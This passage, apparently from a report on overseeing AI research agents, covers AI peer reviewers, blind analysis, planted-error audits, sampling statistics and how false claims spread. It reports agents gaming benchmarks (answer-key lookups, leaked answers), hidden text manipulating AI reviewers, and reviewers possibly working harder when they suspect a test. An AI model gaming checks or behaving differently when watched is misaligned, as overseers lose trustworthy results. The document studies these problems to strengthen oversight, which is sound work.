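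The average correlation can also hide a weakness shared by only some judges. Hossain and colleagues found cases where the measured correlation fell even though several judges failed together and the majority became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to choose how to combine votes. In eight further datasets, that procedure always chose a plain majority vote, so an overseer may not need anything more complicated.

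All of these experiments gave every judge the same text to read. An overseer can also change what the judge has to go on.

### Referees who read and referees who run the code

In the final week of the 936-agent study, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees. Maier reports that it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. In a test, referees that saw only a paper's text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

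An objection from these referees was therefore very weak evidence that a draft was flawed. They objected to 69% of the flawed drafts and 63% of the corrected ones, so an objection multiplies the odds that a draft is flawed by only 1.1. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection raises the probability from 50% to about 52%. An overseer who counted only the 11 catches would have thought the referees were quite good. Sixteen pairs are too few to trust the exact ratio.

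The same kind of criticism became useful once somebody tested it. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that referees considered major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they considered minor. The referees' judgment was informative, since major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely to overturn the conclusion. But an overseer who tests only the major ones will miss some bad results.

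The agent editor also caught problems by reading code. While the referees were temporarily unavailable, it checked three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent examined its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper.

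Model referees can also differ widely in generosity. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) had three models score 253 papers from 1 to 6 under identical instructions. The average score was 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 79 papers that human experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by 2.7 points on average, about three times as much as GPT-5's. Gemini's review called one paper technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its results were cherry-picked. Those models are old now, but an overseer should still compare each referee's scores with that referee's own average before combining them. Authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers with hidden text. Bianchi and colleagues detected it in two submissions, and Torres reports it in the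 figures of published papers.

### Meaning, novelty and importance

Agents in the 936-agent study were much better at producing correct numbers than at interpreting them. Maier reports that 552 abstracts described a null result, meaning a test had found no statistically significant effect. Of these abstracts, 68% presented the null result as proof that there was no effect.

Concluding that two methods perform equally well because a test found no significant difference is a mistake, even if every number is right. Suppose one method answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 66% of a separate 200. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is not statistically significant, but the second method could be anything from 3 points worse to 15 points better. Ruling out a 5-point difference would take about 740 questions per method, even if both scored 60%.

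An overseer can make much of this problem checkable by asking agents to state beforehand the smallest effect that would matter. A program can then test whether the margin of error excludes it. A person still has to judge how small an effect matters, but can usually do so once for a whole group of experiments. Other misreadings are harder to anticipate. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Someone who knew what the graph should look like would probably have been suspicious.

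Novelty is hard to establish because a reviewer has to show that something doesn't exist. Torres describes a test by the sociologist René Bekkers, who asked fifteen AI search tools to find 48 known replications of research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all fifteen together found half. If each tool had independently found 15%, together they would have found 91%. Search tools that use the same indexes miss the same papers, much as judges with similar training make the same mistakes.

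Suppose that 40% of a run's results already exist in the literature and that a search finds the earlier work half the time. If a search finds nothing, there is still a 25% chance that the result is old. The overseer should record what the agent searched and write "no earlier work found" instead of "new". Emailing a specialist may help more than running another ten searches.

The evidence that agents' own work lacks novelty is also weak. In the 936-agent study, two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with human preprints without knowing who wrote them. On a ten-point scale, they rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty, and the agent papers about 2 points higher for rigour. But the models read only the text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges tested in the study failed a basic check involving scrambled text.

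A second comparison found a much larger gap. It found that 90% of human papers on continual learning introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of agents' papers. However, the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' papers had not been through any such selection. Selection probably explains some of the difference, but the gap is so large that it may not explain all of it.

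Judging importance may be the task that an overseer should delegate least. Human reviewers predict importance badly, and a referee agent has no project that would change if the result were true. It helps to ask something more specific than "Is this important?", such as which open problem the result settles or which experiment someone would now cancel. If nobody can name one, the result can wait in the archive without further review.

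### Whether agents can use criticism

Review is also supposed to improve the work, but it mostly didn't in the case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit. The people who wrote those two papers then graded the results.

Each agent could ask a subagent for a review. The subagent saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking their data or methods, although both had more than half of their credit left at the end. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools. The human authors scored the papers 2 and 1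 out of 6. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

The reviews did contain many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, a reviewing agent and a human expert both complained that the traits in one experiment looked hand-picked. But the agent listed this objection among many minor ones, and the author treated them all as about equally serious. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the reviewing agents had recognised bad papers or would have rejected anything. To find out, an overseer would have to give the same reviewers some papers that experts consider good.

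Evidence from two cases and older models is too limited to show how well current agents use criticism, but the failure suggests an easy change. A reviewer should name the objection most likely to sink the paper and describe the evidence that would answer it. Someone other than the author should then decide whether to revise the work or start again, because an agent that has spent five days on an approach seems more likely to add a caveat than to make a new plan.

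### How physics collaborations review a paper

At CMS, internal review starts long before there is a paper to read, and it usually goes like this:

1. The team doing the analysis writes detailed notes and answers questions from the leaders of its working group.
2. An analysis review committee, drawn from outside the team, follows the work and decides when the team may look at the data that could contain the signal.
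3. Every member of the collaboration can comment on the draft.
4. The committee, the authors and others go through the whole paper together, and the publication committee approves it.
5. A journal sends it to anonymous referees.

SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis* explains that the heads of physics and of publications jointly appoint the review committee, so the team doesn't choose its own reviewers. By the time a paper reaches the journal, there are often few problems left to find, and CMS says most papers are published without major changes.

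In a blind analysis, physicists keep the most interesting data hidden until their method is final. They choose the method using simulations and data from regions where they expect no signal, so they can't adjust it, even unconsciously, to make a signal appear. Symmetry's *behind the scenes of the cms experiments 1000th paper* describes a team that went through several rounds of questions before it got permission to look at the hidden data. The team saw the signal within hours and immediately began to ask what its colleagues would criticise.

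An overseer can impose blind analysis on agents more strictly than a collaboration can impose it on people. The agent gets data in which a program has shuffled the outcomes or added a secret offset, writes its full analysis, and submits the code. The overseer then runs that code on the real data, so the agent can't tune its method to the real answer.

Physicists are also strict about reviewing changes. In Discover's *Publishing in Large Collaborations*, a physicist recalls a software bug that barely affected the result. The team still had to present the corrected analysis twice, two weeks apart, and then the whole collaboration had two weeks to comment on each draft. At ALICE, another experiment at CERN, a draft that changes significantly after the comments may need another round. Agents would need only minutes for the same steps, so there is little reason to let a revised claim keep its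 old approval.

ATLAS e-News describes an early paper whose team discovered, by scrutinising its data, that the simulation included too little material in parts of the detector. A member of the review committee had the right expertise and joined the analysis to help. This probably improved the paper, but the committee lost an independent reader. An overseer of AI agents can avoid that loss by copying the reviewer before it starts to help, so that one copy joins the analysis and the other stays independent.

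ATLAS and CMS check each other better than two copies of one detector would, because they use different magnets and different ways of measuring energy. A fault in one design could not explain why both found the Higgs boson. But both can still show the same false signal. In 2015 both saw a small excess of photon pairs that hinted at a particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, but it disappeared in 2016 when the teams had more data.

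### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 a collaboration called OPERA announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. They had gone about 730 kilometres through the Earth, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. OPERA had recorded some 16,000 neutrinos over three years, searched for errors for months, and kept the final timing corrections hidden until the analysis was complete. Some members still declined to sign the paper, and the collaboration asked other physicists to look for a mistake.

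OPERA then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, to rule out an error in estimating when each neutrino had left. The twenty neutrinos it detected also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

In February 2012 OPERA reported that a loose optical fibre, which carried the time signal to its main clock, had made the neutrinos seem about 70 nanoseconds early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In March ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had arrived when light would have. OPERA's members found the loose fibre only after they had announced their result. ICARUS could show that the result was wrong without knowing about the fibre.

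Seven neutrinos were more informative than 16,000 because the same fault didn't affect their timing. Collecting more data had reduced OPERA's random error, and the blind analysis had guarded against wishful choices, but neither could correct a delay that was the same for every neutrino. The repeat experiment had removed only the suspected error it was designed to remove.

### What independence could mean for copies of one model

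When agents built on one model review each other, the model can introduce the same error into every review, just as OPERA's loose cable introduced the same timing error into repeated measurements. Giving each reviewer a fresh memory is still worthwhile because it stops one agent's mistaken argument from persuading the next, but it doesn't remove a misconception that every copy learned in training.

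Physicists on the ATLAS and CMS experiments also learn from the same textbooks, use some of the same simulation software and rely on the same collider. Much of their independence comes from having different instruments, data and code. An overseer with only one good model can do something similar by giving reviewers different evidence instead of different instructions. One reviewer might rerun the experiment on new data, another might write new code from the description, and a third might try to derive a consequence that would be false if the claim were false.

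Even a weak check can be valuable if it misses different errors from the other checks. Suppose a model cannot detect 15% of the errors in a run's papers, and one reviewing agent using that model catches 80% of the rest. One reviewer then catches 68% of all errors, and nine copies catch at most 85%. Suppose also that a test on new data catches only half of all errors, but does so independently of which ones the reviewers catch. One reviewer plus the test catches 84%, about as much as nine reviewers. Nine reviewers plus the test catch about 92%.

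For judgements that no further evidence can settle, such as whether a question was worth asking, the overseer needs people or at least very different models. The panel's disagreements can help decide what to send them. In Kohli's main experiment, the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the majority was wrong on 37% of those. If people had answered all 681 correctly, they would have removed about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 or so errors were on questions where all nine models agreed, so people reviewing only the disagreements would have missed them.

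## Auditing by random sample and by planted errors

Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents at Purdue produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposed laboratory programmes in a few weeks. The two researchers calculated that one person, spending three working days on each, would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review them. Three days is short for a careful check of a full paper, so the true figure is probably higher. If agents produced that much every four weeks, it would take eight full-time reviewers to stop the queue from growing.

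An overseer of many AI research agents has to leave most of their work unread. Checking a random sample gives an estimate of how much of the rest is wrong, and planting known errors shows how many errors the reviewers miss. An audit needs both, because reviewers can find no errors in a sample either when the work is good or when they have missed the errors in it.

### How much a clean sample shows

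Suppose a fraction p of a run's claims contain a serious error. If the overseer checks n claims drawn at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a random sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 claims with no errors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If one of the 60 claims is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%, and if two are wrong, it rises to about 10%. At two hours per claim, checking 60 claims takes 15 working days instead of 160.

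The size of a run hardly affects the limit that a random sample can place on its error rate. *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles* describes an audit in which two people independently checked 100 randomly chosen analyses out of 17,695. If a sample of 100 contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%, whether the run had 17,695 analyses or a million.

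The 3/n rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which is about moderating online posts, gives a formula for reviewers who don't:

measured rate = rp + f(1 − p)

Let r be the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound claims that the reviewer wrongly flags. The BMJ's reviewers caught roughly 30% of major errors. If a reviewer like that raises no false alarms and finds no errors in 60 claims, the overseer can conclude only that 0.3p is below 5%, where p is the true error rate, so p could be as high as 17%. False alarms raise the estimate. If 2% of claims are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones, the measured rate is 6.3%. An overseer who knows r and f can correct for both by calculating (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

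The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but one bad lemma can spoil ten claims in the same paper. Suppose the 60 claims come from only six papers, and errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for the effective number of reviewers then makes those claims equivalent to about 11 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 5% to 24%. Drawing one claim from each of 60 papers is better. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test of AI code review in which the researchers lost one of their results when they corrected for this kind of clustering.

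Finally, the sample has to be random. A program should draw it after the agents submit their work, so that nobody can polish the claims that will be checked or pick the ones that look interesting.

### Checking more where more is at stake

Some errors matter much more than others, so an overseer can group claims by how much an error would matter and sample each group at a different rate. Suppose a run produces 1,000 claims, and other agents are building on 50 of them. The overseer checks all 50 and finds 3 wrong, then checks 60 of the other 950 and finds 2 wrong. The second check suggests about 32 errors among the 950, which makes about 35 in the whole run, or 3.5%. Dividing the 5 errors found by the 110 claims checked would give 4.5%, because the sample overrepresents the claims that other agents are building on.

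Auditors can also group findings by the kind of conclusion an agent reached. *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation* used agents to explain how pairs of gene-regulating proteins work together. To compare its system with a single agent, the study drew ten findings at random from each of five classes, including "unresolved" and "artifact". A plain random sample of 50 might have contained hardly any from a rare class.

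An overseer may prefer to read whatever looks most suspicious. That removes more errors than random reading does, but it can't measure how many are left. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation. If a share b of the claims is read, and this catches a share R of all the errors, the error rate among the unread claims is

p(1 − R)/(1 − b)

Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and the most suspicious 20% of claims contain 60% of the errors. If the overseer checks and corrects those, 5% of the remaining claims are wrong, compared with 10% if the overseer checks a random 20% instead. But the overseer can't know what share of the errors the suspicious claims contain without also checking a random sample of the claims that looked fine, so it is sensible to set aside time for both.

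### Stopping early and starting again

Fixing the sample size in advance wastes work when the answer is obvious after a few claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend sequential designs, in which the overseer decides after every claim whether to continue. One standard version compares two error rates. Suppose the overseer is happy with 2%, would refuse 10%, and accepts a 5% risk of either mistake. The rules are then:

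- Accept the batch after 35 clean claims in a row from the start.
- Each time a claim turns out to be wrong, add 19 to the number of clean claims needed.
- Reject the batch if errors come too quickly, such as two in the first 5 claims or three in the first 25.

This takes about 50 claims on average if the true rate is 2%, and a little over 30 if it is 10%. A fixed sample with the same risks would need about 90. The overseer has to set the rules beforehand, because someone who keeps sampling until the results look good will eventually accept a bad batch.

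An audit's error estimate applies only to the model, prompts and tools that produced the sampled work. A new model may make fewer errors, but it may also make different ones that reviewers haven't learned to notice. Gusev and Bernal Neira would repeat the audit whenever the models change, and overseers should also repeat it when the prompts change. In one experiment described below, a longer prompt raised an agent's error detection rate by more than 30 percentage points, with the same model and tools. At Purdue, the earliest runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, while most of the others used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An overseer whose results come from several models should record which one produced each claim and sample each model's claims separately.

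### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who read the same work can estimate how many errors neither of them found. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the method to a 1975 suggestion by the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's errors, which suggests that they caught about half of all the errors. The total would then be about 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. In general, if they find a and b errors with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c.

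The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a corrected version, which also gives a margin of error:

total = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

Here that comes to 59.5, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70, so anywhere from 0 to 20 errors could remain.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the work contains 100 errors, including 40 that neither reviewer can see. If the first reviewer catches two thirds of the other 60 and the second independently catches half, they will again find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The formula still gives 60, so the reviewers will believe that 10 errors remain when there are 50.

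Even a modest correlation between two reviewers' catches can make Pólya's formula badly underestimate how many errors remain. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested two AI reviewers on the same 177 planted errors. One caught 70.6% and the other 61.0%, and the correlation between their catches was only 0.27. From those figures, the two together found about 146 errors, and Pólya's formula would put the total at about 155. Although that total is fairly close to 177, it implies that only 9 errors remained, when there were really about 31.

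Both reviewers did worse on some kinds of error than on others, which accounts for part of the overlap. Estimating each kind separately should therefore help. For errors in numbers and in citations, the correlation between the two reviewers was close to zero.

### The false signal at LIGO

LIGO uses two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, to look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time. It shares its data with Virgo, a detector in Italy. LIGO describes how the two collaborations tested in 2010 whether they would recognise such a wave, which nobody had yet detected directly.

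The analysts agreed in advance that a few chosen members could secretly add none, one or several false signals to the data. The number would stay in a sealed "Blind Injection Envelope" until the analysis was complete.

On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. Scientists on duty noticed it within minutes and recognised the rising "chirp" expected when two black holes or neutron stars spiral into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The collaboration alerted partners with telescopes, who photographed that part of the sky to look for an afterglow.

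Everybody knew that the signal might be a plant, but they agreed to treat it as real. Over the next six months they did the following:

1. Several teams looked for a fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and found no plausible one.
2. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years.
3. They estimated the masses of the two objects and their position in the sky.
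4. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, and prepared the data for release.
5. A separate detection committee rechecked the work.
6. Everyone voted on whether the evidence was good enough to announce, and the result was a unanimous yes.

On 14 March 2011, with 300 people present in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on a video link, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations opened the envelope and learned that the Big Dog signal had been planted as a test.

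The analysts had found the signal and reconstructed its shape well, but two of their conclusions didn't match the contents of the envelope. They had reported two black holes in Canis Major, whereas the planted signal was meant to represent a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Within hours they discovered that the mistakes were in the planted signal. The team that made it had used old software, which had an outdated model of the wave and gave the signal the wrong sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they got the right answers.

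Besides testing the search software, the exercise showed that hundreds of people could go from an alert to an approved paper, and it revealed faults in the tools that made the false signals. Not knowing whether the signal was real also affected how people worked. According to LIGO slides (2017), some members hoped for a Nobel Prize and others assumed the signal was fake, and the possibility that it had been planted gave each of them a reason to question their own view.

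But catching one planted signal is weak evidence of how often the collaboration would catch a signal, since a group that catches only 5% of them would still pass a single test one time in twenty. LIGO measured the sensitivity of its searches with many simulated signals that it didn't hide, and used the secret signal to test whether people would make the right decision.

Secret plants also create doubt about real results. After LIGO's first real detection in September 2015, Evans (2015) had to consider whether somebody had faked it. The official system was easy to rule out because nobody knew at the time how to add a signal to the detectors. Evans also considered "rogue" plants that nobody had recorded, such as altered data files or hidden hardware. The Big Dog is still in the public archive, where GWOSC's *blind_injection* entry labels it as a simulated signal.

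### Planting errors in agents' work

An overseer can run a similar exercise on reviewers, human or agent. Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted up to four errors in every copy, at most one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general argument. Some errors were subtle, such as a small discrepancy between the abstract and the text, and others blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Reviewers also received an untouched copy, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

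The results for three of the strongest reviewers on the astrophysics papers were:

| Planted error | SKEPTHICAL (several models and tools) | GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | Claude Code, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 27% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| General argument | 82% | 73% | 56% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 61% |

An overseer can learn more from the rows than from the totals. All three reviewers were weak on citations in astrophysics. SKEPTHICAL, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, did best there because it has to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. An overseer who saw this could make fetching compulsory. On the untouched copies, 30% of the objections that leading systems raised to the mathematics in astrophysics papers were clearly false, as were 67% in machine learning papers.

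For a parallel run, the procedure could look like this:

1. Pick finished drafts at random and copy them to a place that the working agents can't read.
2. Plant a few errors of different kinds in some copies and leave others untouched.
3. Have someone confirm that every plant really is an error. LIGO's bugs show why this matters.
4. Record the plants in a sealed list, with a hash of each altered file.
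5. Mix the copies into the ordinary review queue.
6. Count how many plants the reviewers catch, and how many of their objections to untouched copies are false.
7. Delete the altered copies and search the shared workspace for anything that came from them.

The number of planted errors limits how much the test can show, just as sample size does in a random audit. If reviewers catch all 12 planted errors, the lower limit on their catch rate is about 75%. Showing a catch rate of at least 90% takes about 30 planted errors with no misses. The whole astrophysics test, including the reviewers and the models that judged their reviews, cost about $520, so model fees are not a serious obstacle.

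The catch rate can also be used to estimate the number of real errors. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and 15 remain. But this works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If they are harder to find and reviewers catch only 35% of them, there were 100, and 65 remain.

Planting errors that are hard enough to find takes some work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found the errors in the first set, so Litvak started deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported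 every measure they took. Reviewers seem to be much better at noticing mistakes than omissions.

Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones agents really make. The best source of realistic errors is probably the run's own history. Agents at Purdue first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Other agents later audited the work and found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the program was repaired, only 188 of the old certificates passed, and a new attempt certified 203. None of the bounds was found to be false, but many of their justifications were invalid. An overseer could put the old fault back into a copy of the repaired program and see whether a fresh reviewer finds it.

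Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of hidden faults in the work of two AI research systems. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the cases were sound. With records of how the work was done, they were right 81.5% of the time. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that some reviewers give only their five to ten most important comments, so they miss many small planted errors without necessarily being poor reviewers. To score them fairly, an overseer should count serious planted errors separately.

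Agents may also recognise a test. An altered sentence can differ in style from the text around it, and an agent with access to the original file can compare the two. If a reviewing agent works harder when it suspects a test, its catch rate on planted errors will be higher than in ordinary work. LIGO dealt with this problem by telling everyone that any signal might be planted. An overseer can likewise tell reviewers that any draft might contain planted errors, and keep planting them at unpredictable times so that no draft seems safe to skim.

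### How experts graded the mouse-brain reports

The mouse-brain run shows how little a small expert review can establish if the reviewers aren't asked whether the work is right. According to EconoTimes, the researchers compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the many-agent system and one from a single agent. Experts gave 60 judgements without knowing which was which. They preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, and called 5 ties.

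凤凰网 reports that the graders were biology experts who considered novelty, supporting evidence, priority for further research and confidence. Neither outlet explains how the researchers chose the 20 pairs. If they drew the pairs at random, the result describes the run as a whole, but if they picked the most interesting genes, it may not.

Sixty judgements of 20 pairs also contain less information than 60 judgements of 60 different pairs. The margin of error on the 75% preference would be about 11 percentage points if all the judgements were independent, and about 19 points if experts looking at the same pair always agreed. Even with the larger margin, the many-agent reports would probably be ahead.

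But an expert can prefer a wrong explanation. The many-agent reports drew on far more literature, which may have made them both better supported and more persuasive. One lead connected the gene Dctn1 with cholesterol production and, more speculatively, with the loss of brain cells, but grading cannot settle whether that lead is correct.

The researchers could also have planted errors here by giving some agents data in which a program had swapped the gene labels. If those agents had still produced explanations that experts liked, the experts' preference would be very little evidence about the biology. Testing 30 randomly chosen leads in the laboratory would be a better check, though much slower.

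### Accepting results on agent review alone

If audits can measure how well agents review, an overseer might let some results through without a person reading them. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for this, provided that experts check random samples of what the agents accept and publish the error rate. Each kind of result would move to agent-only review once audits showed that agents judge it at least as well as people do, and would return to human review if a later audit showed otherwise.

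They argue mainly that the alternative, human review, is worse than it looks. Human reviewers miss most planted errors. If careers depended on approving agents' work, people would be tempted to sign off on more than they had read, and nobody could tell which approved work had actually been reviewed. At Purdue, agents found every error that the two researchers know of before either of them had looked at the work. But this evidence is limited, because the researchers did not review the same material independently and so can't say what the agents missed.

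A more serious objection is that the published error rate depends on how many errors the auditing experts catch. If they catch only a third of serious errors, a published rate of 2% means a true rate of about 6%. Planted errors can show how many the experts miss, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Experts and agents may also share a blind spot, in which case the experts will approve the agents' mistakes.

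Authors can adapt as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to deceive them, and another in which rewording a paper changed its score even though the content stayed the same. Agents that try again after every rejection could learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the research, and last month's audit would not show that they had since started doing this. This is a good reason to sample continuously and to hide the reviewers' scores from the agents that write the papers.

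People may also want to read a result for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It could be dangerous if correct, or they may need to understand it to decide where the field should go next. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept both reasons, but think a field should state them openly as policy rather than present them as a claim that agents can't review.

How much accuracy an overseer needs depends on how much work a mistake would waste. Suppose a person takes two hours to check a claim and catches 70% of serious errors. If accepting a wrong claim wastes 20 hours of later work, checking saves time only when more than 2/(0.7 × 20), or about 14%, of the claims are wrong. If an audit of 60 claims finds no serious errors, that is enough to show that the error rate is below 14%, even after allowing for the errors the auditor misses. Many routine results could therefore be accepted after review by agents alone.

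If a wrong claim would waste 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, the threshold falls to 0.14%. To show that the error rate is below that, even a perfect auditor would have to check about 2,100 claims without finding an error, which would take more than two years. For claims like these, having a person read each one is much easier.

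## Stopping one error from spreading

An audit may show that about 2% of a run's claims are wrong without showing which ones. These errors matter more when agents share a workspace and build on each other's results, because one wrong claim can then spoil many later ones.

### How a false claim becomes a premise

Suppose an agent times a single training run with a faulty timer and posts that removing a certain layer makes training 20% faster. A second agent repeats the figure in a summary without saying that it came from one run. A third removes the layer from all its experiments. A fourth finds the claim in three documents and takes it as confirmed, although all three rely on the same faulty measurement.

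According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), errors spread when agents treat each other's output as premises, when repetition makes a claim look better supported, and when agents store unchecked claims for later use. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes measuring this spread by the share of agents that have adopted one false statement. By this measure, the group has reached a false consensus if the share stays above a set threshold for several rounds, which separates a lasting error from one that agents soon correct. This problem differs from herding, which narrows what agents try, because a false premise can spoil work even on approaches that agents chose independently.

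A wrong report of failure can spread too. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that share a code repository. In one experiment, 12 agents tried to improve the design of a small language model. Early on, one agent proposed a new component, which was rejected after it did badly in a test on 128 examples. Other agents tested it again on 512 examples and then on the full development set, and it became part of the winning design. The smaller test had ranked five of twelve pairs of models wrongly, and the larger test ranked one pair wrongly. If the agents had accepted the first result as final, they would have missed their best design.

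### The chance of a bad premise

If each earlier claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a result that rests on k of them depends on at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k

| Error rate | 10 earlier claims | 30 earlier claims | 100 earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

At a 2% error rate, a result that depends on 30 earlier claims has about a 45% chance of including a false one among them. To bring that chance below 5%, the error rate would have to be under 0.2%.

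The number k includes the claims that the premises rest on. If an agent uses three claims, each of those rests on three more, and each of those on another three, the result depends on 39 claims, of which the agent may have read only the first three.

The formula overstates the danger when a false premise doesn't affect the result. For example, a paper may quote a wrong figure in its introduction and never use it. If a false premise changes the result only 30% of the time, the risk from 30 premises falls from 45% to 17%. Giving each premise a second, independent justification reduces the risk even more. If each justification fails 2% of the time, the chance that any of the 30 premises loses both is only about 1.2%.

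The formula underestimates the danger if agents reuse false claims more often than true ones. This is plausible, because surprising results attract attention and are more likely to be wrong. If 2% of claims are false but agents reuse them three times as often as the rest, nearly 6% of premises are false. A result with 30 premises then has an 83% chance of depending on at least one false premise.

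*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that agents can also share an error from the start. Suppose 1,000 results all use one program that has a 2% chance of containing a serious bug. If the bug exists, all 1,000 results fail together, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### What citations do to a weak claim

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one biomedical claim through the literature. The claim was that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles.

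Greenberg mapped 675 citations about the claim among 242 papers. Experiments had produced evidence on both sides, but about 94% of the citations to the original data went to papers that supported the claim. Papers with no data of their own then repeated it and cited each other, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths that supported the claim. An overseer who counts how many documents repeat a claim could be misled in the same way, so it is much safer to count the separate experiments behind it.

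Retracting a paper only partly solves the problem. In 2012, Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray compared retracted biomedical papers with similar ones and found that retraction caused a severe and lasting drop in citations. But in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after its retraction and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of those citations are probably harmless. An overseer who keeps good records can reach everyone who has already used a paper, which journals have no reliable way to do.

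Several papers that agree may still be weak evidence if the same people wrote them. In *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans compared 51,292 published claims about how a drug affects a gene with a separate, standardised set of experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers about 45% more often. Among claims with more than one published finding, those from centralised communities, where a few researchers appear on many of the papers, were less likely to hold up.

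The study is observational, so centralised communities may differ from others in ways it didn't measure. But a run whose agents all share one model, one codebase and one set of notes is more centralised than almost any human field. An overseer should probably give ten agreeing papers from such a run much less weight than ten from separate groups.

### A widely used lemma with a gap

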